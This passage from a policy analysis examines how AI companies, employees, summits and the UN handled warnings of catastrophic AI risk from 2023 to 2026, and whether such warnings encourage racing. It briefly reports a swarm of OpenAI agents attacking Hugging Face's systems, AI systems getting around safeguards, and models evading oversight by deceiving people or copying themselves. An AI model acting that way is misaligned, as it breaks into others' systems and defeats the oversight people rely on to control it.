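The Future of Life Institute tracks such statements for its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on how they handle risk. One thing it assesses is how openly they discuss extreme dangers. Its findings in late 2025 were roughly as follows:

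| Company | In the company's own publications | By its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly | Regularly, and on their own initiative |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes, in a more optimistic tone than before |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely | Regularly, though Google's own leaders do not |
| Meta | Rarely | Rarely, and often to dismiss the idea |
| xAI | No | Musk has often raised it |
| Z.ai | No | Increasingly |
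| DeepSeek | No, though some staff have begun to | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely | Rarely |

The institute is hardly a neutral judge, since it organised the March 2023 letter. A company can also score well on openness about danger without changing anything it builds. The assessments still show that the industry had no common position, and that positions differed even within Google.

In October 2025 the institute published a second, much more demanding appeal. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably and strong public support. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed it, while Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, who lead his main American rivals, did not. But Z.ai went on releasing more capable models.

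### The calls to slow down in 2026

The American leaders' warnings grew stronger again in 2026. Amodei wrote in January that he disliked "doomerism", which he thought often sounded like religion or science fiction. But SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing, "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to control. They wrote that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

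On 12 September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

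1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that somebody can check whether they keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt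 to get rules written in the companies' own favor.

Anthropic partly met that challenge. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

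Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on better models. Amodei wants the law to require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Anthropic's shorter wait is unsurprising, since its rivals are not waiting at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 8% that morning. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not think the company had made a painful sacrifice.

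### The charge that extinction talk is an industry strategy

Some critics think the warnings were useful to the companies from the start. One is Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the warnings with the tobacco industry's defence of smoking. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies draw attention to a hypothetical future harm so that people will worry less about present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and will believe that only the makers of AI can control it.

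Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act when the 2023 warnings appeared. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken the Act. He thinks it is more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan.

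The sequence is consistent with his argument, but also with others. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, but the final Act includes them and places the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. If fear of extinction influenced the law at all, it may well have added obligations for the companies that are supposed to have benefited.

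Bareis and two colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology make a similar charge in the journal *AI and Ethics*, accusing Musk, Altman and others of "strategic opportunism" in spreading alarming claims that bring them attention, political power and investment. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also found several papers that tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, which most technical accounts of the risk do not require.

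The review gives fairly good evidence that much of this academic literature is speculative. It offers much less evidence about motives, because Bareis and colleagues studied scholars' assumptions rather than companies' actions. They make the accusation of opportunism in their introduction. Their list of Silicon Valley figures who spread such claims also includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who published an essay in 2023 dismissing the idea that AI will kill everyone.

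#### The warnings are older than the companies

The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that they predate the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI and long before it had a product to sell. Many people who give the same warning today have no AI company to promote. Bengio is a university researcher, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

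For years, the largest technology companies also mostly played down the risk of extinction, though one would expect them to talk about it most if doing so were good for business. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, called the idea of existential risk "complete B.S."

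This is a strong reply to the claim that the industry invented the danger, but a weaker one to the claim that some companies have made use of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited staff and raised money by arguing that somebody careful should build advanced AI first, and a leader could profit from that argument while fully believing it. The argument works only if the technology is both dangerous and inevitable.

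### How to tell sincerity from strategy

A warning that costs nothing is weak evidence, because a company that did not mean it might say the same thing. Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic, and that 90% of sincere companies would warn of extinction but so would 60% of strategic ones. After hearing the warning, the legislator should put the chance that the company is sincere at

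(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

which is barely better than before. Now suppose that the company campaigns for a law that would seriously cut its own profits, something that half of sincere companies but only 5% of strategic ones would do. The chance then rises from 50% to about 91%. What companies do when a bill might pass is therefore much more informative than what they sign.

OpenAI's record on this is poor. In 2022 it argued to European officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models and made developers liable for catastrophes. The governor vetoed the bill that September. Bareis and colleagues cite it as an example of how extinction fears shape policy, but much of the industry fought it, which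 is hard to reconcile with the view that those fears serve the industry.

Anthropic's record is better, though mixed. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as arguing that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for one weak national law and protection from lawsuits.

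Support for rules that require audits and outside evaluators is harder to interpret, because a rich company can afford them more easily than a small rival. Support for a limit on the speed of progress is better evidence of commitment to safety, since such a limit holds back the leading companies most. But Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He is probably right, so his support for such a limit does not show how much he would give up for safety.

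Private documents might reveal more about whether AI company leaders believe their own warnings. Lawsuits in the 1990s exposed the tobacco companies because their internal papers contradicted their public claims. The nearest equivalent for AI so far, a May 2015 email from Altman to Musk that came out through litigation, suggests no such contradiction. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, that the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. He seems to have believed in the danger and to have treated it from the beginning as a reason to build AI.

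### Staff who quit and staff who stay

Employees can also warn of the danger, and they usually have less to gain from doing so. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he insisted the fears inside the companies were not a "marketing stunt".

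*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Coxon's argument in more detail. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who saw the hazards kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

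Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, so he resembles the atomic scientists more closely than a campaigner would. He also left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and employees who resign generally lose any shares they have not yet earned. None of this makes his forecast correct, but it is hard to see what he stood to gain by making it.

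Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. His figure can't be calculated from past extinctions by AI, since there are none on record, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is. His admission that there is no plan is arguably more important, because he has direct knowledge of that subject. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

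David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he criticized the company for releasing products, then looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of care that people take with nuclear power plants. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

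Staff have weaknesses as messengers too. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Those who stay cannot say everything they know. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure. Until May 2024, it also asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned.

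In October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who follow this advice will be freer to speak, but the companies will lose some of those most likely to notice a problem and object. Amodei's account of hiring suggests that departures could still influence the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If recruits have that much influence, a steady loss of respected researchers should worry a company more than an open letter does.

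### What the companies ask governments to do

When it comes to asking for extraordinary measures, the company leaders have been much more cautious than their language suggests.

| Appeal | Main request | Support from heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training more powerful systems for six months | Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
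| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban its development until it is safe and the public agrees | Zhang |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Develop the tools for slowing down | Amodei |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators and coordinated limits on speed | Amodei, with general agreement from Altman, Musk and Hassabis |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | A law on testing, evaluators and the pace of development | Amodei |

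The only clearly extraordinary requests are the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 call for a ban, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed neither. Of the proposals they have supported, Amodei's legal waiting period comes closest to extraordinary. Governments often make companies wait before selling products such as new drugs, but this rule would restrict how a company uses its own invention inside its laboratory. It still falls well short of a moratorium. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

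His position is consistent, because he believes that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But Mowshowitz, who supports many of his proposals, considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate". Listeners who hear that everyone may die, and then that the company will wait 14 days, could also reasonably decide that the speaker does not mean the warning. President Donald Trump had already dismissed the fears as exaggerated and blamed "very negative forces" for them, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

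Company leaders are more credible about the danger than about the remedy. They have an interest in avoiding strict regulation, and admitting the danger works against it. Senator Bernie Sanders used their admissions when he announced a bill to pause AI development, noting that "the very people building this technology" admit the threat. But the remedies they propose mostly let them stay in business and keep their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Even if his concern is genuine, his company's position is a reason for someone else to set the pace. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, welcomed Amodei's plan but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues.

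This caution also makes Sears's theory harder to test, because the May 2023 statement contained no specific measure for a government to refuse. Requests for a pause or a ban are better tests of whether macrosecuritization is failing, and these have come mainly from outside the leading American companies or from people who have left them.

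## Catastrophic risk at the AI summits and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Governments have responded to the warnings about AI mainly by meeting and signing declarations. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Diplomats bargain over almost every phrase in these declarations, so the wording is fairly good evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but much weaker evidence of what they were willing to do, because none of the four summits produced a binding duty.

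### What governments signed at four summits

Less than a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning in a speech. But he added that people need not lose sleep over the danger and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

The governments at the summit used milder language. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models and of problems in controlling them, but it did not mention extinction. The governments promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, support a network of scientists and meet again.

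South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union made safety one of three "inter-related goals", along with innovation and inclusivity. Ministers described the danger more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul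 summit* (2024).

In Seoul the UK government also announced voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, including OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, these commitments are the closest that any of the summits came to an extraordinary measure, but nobody had the power to enforce them.

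The ministers' thresholds did not appear in the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), which met in Paris less than nine months later. The only risks governments named there were to "information integrity", such as false news. The declaration they adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi never uses the words "risk" or "safety" but uses "voluntary" ten times.

| Summit | Official text | Wording on catastrophic risk | Who signed | Main promise |
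|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | More research and more summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | None | 10 countries and the EU, including the United States | Cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "Severe risks", including evasion of human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Work on risk thresholds |
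| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | Wider access and more dialogue |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | None | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI resources |

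New Delhi was the only one of these summits at which all three of Sears's great powers endorsed the main text. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. This probably made it easier to endorse.

### The retreat at Paris

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington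 Times, 2025).

Vance argued mostly about jobs, investment and staying ahead, and did not deny the danger in any detail. Later in the speech, however, he warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. In Ruzicka's terms, he mainly told the audience that AI was not a security issue. Under Sears's theory, one would expect him to have said more about the rival.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement, as Hamrakura's *AI Action Summit Calls for Human-Centric Approach* (2025) reported. Their refusals differed. A British government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. Britain's stated complaint was therefore partly that the text did too little about danger, though critics suspected the government simply wanted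 to stay close to Washington.

#### Four explanations

The new government in Washington accounts well for the American refusal, but the change of theme came earlier. Associated Press (2025) described a widening rift between a hands-off United States, a Europe that favored strict rules and a China that was expanding AI through state-backed companies. In May 2024, almost six months before Donald Trump won the election, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France.

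France had commercial reasons to prefer a summit about opportunity. It is home to Mistral AI, one of Europe's few developers of advanced models, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce about €109 billion of AI investment. India's summit a year later ended with a "$200 billion boost", according to Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's remarks as "a much-needed paradigm shift". This shows that companies liked the change, but not that they caused it. Sunak held a summit about safety even though he also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

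Fading novelty may partly explain the decline in interest. ChatGPT was almost a year old when governments met at Bletchley and more than two years old by the Paris summit. But if fading novelty had been the main cause, interest should have kept falling. It returned in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so attention seems to depend more on events than on the age of the warning.

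The fourth explanation is that more countries took part and many had other priorities. A government whose citizens barely have access to AI has good reason to care more about access than about superintelligence. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" towards spreading AI's benefits. But poorer countries did not start this shift. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all joined the Bletchley Declaration, and leaders from ten rich countries and the European Union were the first to set safety beside two other goals, in Seoul.

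The best explanation for why catastrophe disappeared from the agenda seems to be that the host chose other subjects, in large part for money. The new American government better explains why the United States then refused to sign even the text that remained. Paris is therefore a poor example of a great power rejecting a warning made on humanity's behalf. The text was mostly about access, energy and jobs, and nobody at the summit had asked the United States to accept a limit on dangerous AI.

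### Whether Bletchley was ever a success

People who regret the retreat often treat Bletchley as a lost consensus. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lends support to this view by calling the declaration a "landmark agreement", though it describes the agreement as covering AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

Whether it was a successful securitization depends on the definition of success. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that the audience accept the threat widely enough to make emergency measures politically possible, even if no one adopted them. Sears required states to act.

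Bletchley clearly fails Sears's test, and it probably fails the lower one too. The governments there acknowledged that a catastrophe was possible, but they also stressed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and said that each country might classify the risks differently. This is risk-based framing as Corry defined it. Nobody could plausibly have cited the declaration the next day as grounds for a moratorium. Vance easily set the subject aside 15 months later, which also suggests that the governments' acceptance of the danger had never been deep.

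The best argument for Bletchley is that the United States and China signed the same warning two weeks after the American government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Rivalry evidently does not stop great powers from describing a common danger. It is harder to say whether they would still have signed if the text had required either of them to give something up.

Vague agreements sometimes lead to strict ones. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that did not limit any chemical, and two years later they agreed on a treaty that did. The 1992 climate convention is a less encouraging precedent, because emissions kept rising even as governments continued to meet. AI diplomacy did worse than either at first, because within two summits governments had stopped mentioning catastrophic risk.

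### The call for red lines

Campaigners tried to put a specific demand back on the agenda in September 2025. As world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of prohibited AI behaviours and uses, with strong enforcement. The organisers' suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission.

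Unlike the May 2023 statement, the call had a deadline and included a demand that governments could refuse. It was also easier to accept than a ban on superintelligence. A government that never meant to let AI control nuclear launches would give up very little by agreeing to prohibit it, but a red line against self-improving AI could stop companies' most valuable research.

Two days later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, replied at the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The New Delhi declaration in February 2026 contained no red lines. By early December, with less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments had still not reached an agreement on them.

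### The return of the danger in 2026

The subject quickly returned in September 2026, after the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 14 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, published an open letter warning of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". Global Issues reports that he wanted the countries where the leading companies are based to make them check their effects on human rights and report serious incidents, and to have their models' abilities verified. He urged the United States and China by name to align their rules so that competition did not become a "race to the bottom".

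Türk used "existential" loosely. His letter was as much about rights to life, food, privacy and health as about extinction, and he proposed nothing beyond what governments already demand of other dangerous industries. It shows how the language of survival can return without any request for emergency measures.

#### The General Assembly

A week later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. They wrote that AI must remain under human control, and noted that AI systems had recently got around safeguards and broken into real systems.

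The leaders asked for three things:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability.

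The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for binding safety measures. That description fits the first request, but the third, which would matter most for relations between states, is only for governments to explore an idea.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how informally the coalition came together. Støre texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. Støre attributed the American absence to Trump's attitude, which he recalled as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." The quotation is Støre's paraphrase, but it matches almost exactly the obstacle Sears predicted.

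The same day, the UN's new scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). On 22 September, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. The next day, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. Amodei warned that AI, if managed badly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*).

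That briefing put the warning to the audience that matters most in Sears's theory, since the United States, Russia and China are all permanent members of the council. Unlike a summit, the council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But each of the three can veto them, and disagreement over the veto was one reason the Baruch Plan failed in 1946.

#### The Paris Call

Macron held another meeting on 9 November 2026, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised to develop common ways of evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Unlike the statement Macron's government drafted in 2025, the *Paris Call* listed "loss of control" among the risks. The companies that signed also committed to being able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

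*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one of the ten companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the text remains open to new signatories, which may explain the additional countries. Neither list includes China, Google, Meta or the United States, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussion.

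CeSIA, a French safety group that had helped organise the red lines call, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. The text supports this complaint. Developers will help independent evaluators "where appropriate", and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The signatories set no common limit on how dangerous a model may be. The promise about shutting models down is stronger because it covers unreleased systems, but the company still decides whether to use the switch.

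#### Guterres's deadline

At a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common minimum standards for advanced AI and common ways to verify the risks. He compared this to how governments hold the makers of aircraft and medicines to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

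Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also reports that the industry is divided, with the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanting to move ahead as fast as possible. It adds that Trump brought executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

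The Barbados meeting is useful evidence about whether wider participation dilutes the warning. Its final document was called the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, but it urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, however, said participants also wanted an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control. Poorer countries apparently see no conflict between wanting access to AI and wanting it controlled, and a proposal that offers both will probably attract more of them than a warning alone.

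### How the declarations fare on the three tests

The first test is whether the great powers say that the threat is to humanity. The United States and China came closest at Bletchley, where they described a catastrophe but did not say that everyone might die. Since then, the United States has joined one summit text that mentions loss of control, the ministers' statement in Seoul, and China has joined none. Russia has signed only the New Delhi declaration, which mentions no danger.

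No great power signed the strongest texts of 2026, and the one text that all three endorsed is the weakest. This is partly because a text that asks for less is easier for everyone to sign, so the signatures don't show that American and Chinese officials do not believe in the danger. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that repeating the warning at larger and larger meetings will persuade the great powers.

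The second test is whether they accept extraordinary measures. They have not, but most of these texts did not propose any. Mandatory testing, incident reports and outside evaluators are ordinary regulation. Even if every government adopted the Norwegian and Finnish proposals and Guterres's framework, macrosecuritization would not have succeeded, because no government would have accepted a limit beyond normal politics. An enforced ban on self-improving AI would be such a limit, and campaigners for red lines wanted that sort of agreement by the end of 2026.

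The third test is whether the danger has shrunk, and the summits have left little to measure. The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are the easiest to check. OpenAI was among the signatories, and two years later its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that a signatory can lose control of its systems, and that the commitments did not give outsiders a way to see it coming. It does not prove that the commitments were useless, since they may have prevented other failures that nobody heard about.

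Sears's theory explains little about a coalition like Støre's, because it treats the great powers as the audience that counts. Yet the coalition's members are large customers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. If Canada, Australia and the whole European Union did this together, American companies would have to comply or lose a great deal of money, whatever the US government thought. These governments would then have real influence over the models that companies sell, but much less over a model that a company trains in the United States and uses only for its own research. Amodei and many of his employees think the worst danger may begin with models used this way.

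## Whether warnings about AI's power encouraged governments to race

People who fear a race to build a technology may help start one by warning that the technology could end the world, because the warning also implies that it is immensely powerful. A government that believes in the power but doubts the danger has a new reason to build the technology before its rivals do.

If warnings about AI's power have encouraged governments to race, they have been counterproductive. Sears treated humanity securitization and national securitization as competitors for leaders' attention, but in this case appeals on behalf of humanity would also have given nationalists some of their best arguments.

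### How a warning can become a reason to race

A well-known precedent is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might already be working on them. The letter started the American work on a bomb: Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee that month. But the committee's first budget was only $6,000. Technical evidence did more than the letter to expand the project, which became large only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical.

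A simple model shows which part of a warning matters. Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the chance that advanced AI would give its owner decisive power, and *q* the chance that the owner would then lose control of it. Score a safe victory as 1 and a loss of control as −3. On average, building the system is worth

*p* × [(1 − *q*) − 3*q*] = *p* × (1 − 4*q*)

For a leader who puts *p* at 10% and *q* at 5%, building the system is worth 0.08. If a warning persuades this leader that *p* is 50% but raises *q* only to 10%, the value rises to 0.30, nearly four times as much. If the warning instead raises *q* to 40%, the value falls to −0.30 and the leader wants to stop.

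The scores are invented, but whatever they are, *p* doesn't affect whether building is a good idea. A higher *p* only strengthens the leader's preference for whichever option is better given *q*. With these scores, building stops being a good idea when *q* passes 25%, though the threshold is higher for a leader who expects a rival to build the system anyway. Warnings should therefore encourage racing when they convince leaders that AI is powerful but not that it is hard to control.

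In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it might lead developers to neglect safety and make rivals less willing to cooperate. A few months earlier, Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The paper was about politicians and companies that describe AI as a contest. Whether extinction warnings cause others to talk that way is a separate question.

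### From the 2018 commission to a new Manhattan Project

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In its final report in 2021, the commission asked the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until the total reached $32 billion in 2026. The main reason it gave was military and economic competition with China. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, dismissed the extinction warnings and said in May 2018 that Elon Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI. At least one of the people who did most to promote the race evidently did so for reasons other than the warnings.

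A different body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give the project a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. It expected AGI to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", but neither measure addressed how to control it.

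The commission gave almost no evidence that China was in such a race, and it mentioned AGI only in the passages that recommended building it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes him saying that the first countries to exploit a new technology can shift the balance of power.

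Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the project to his fellow commissioners, was asked in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) whether people might lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way", which Americans would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, said he would be more worried if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

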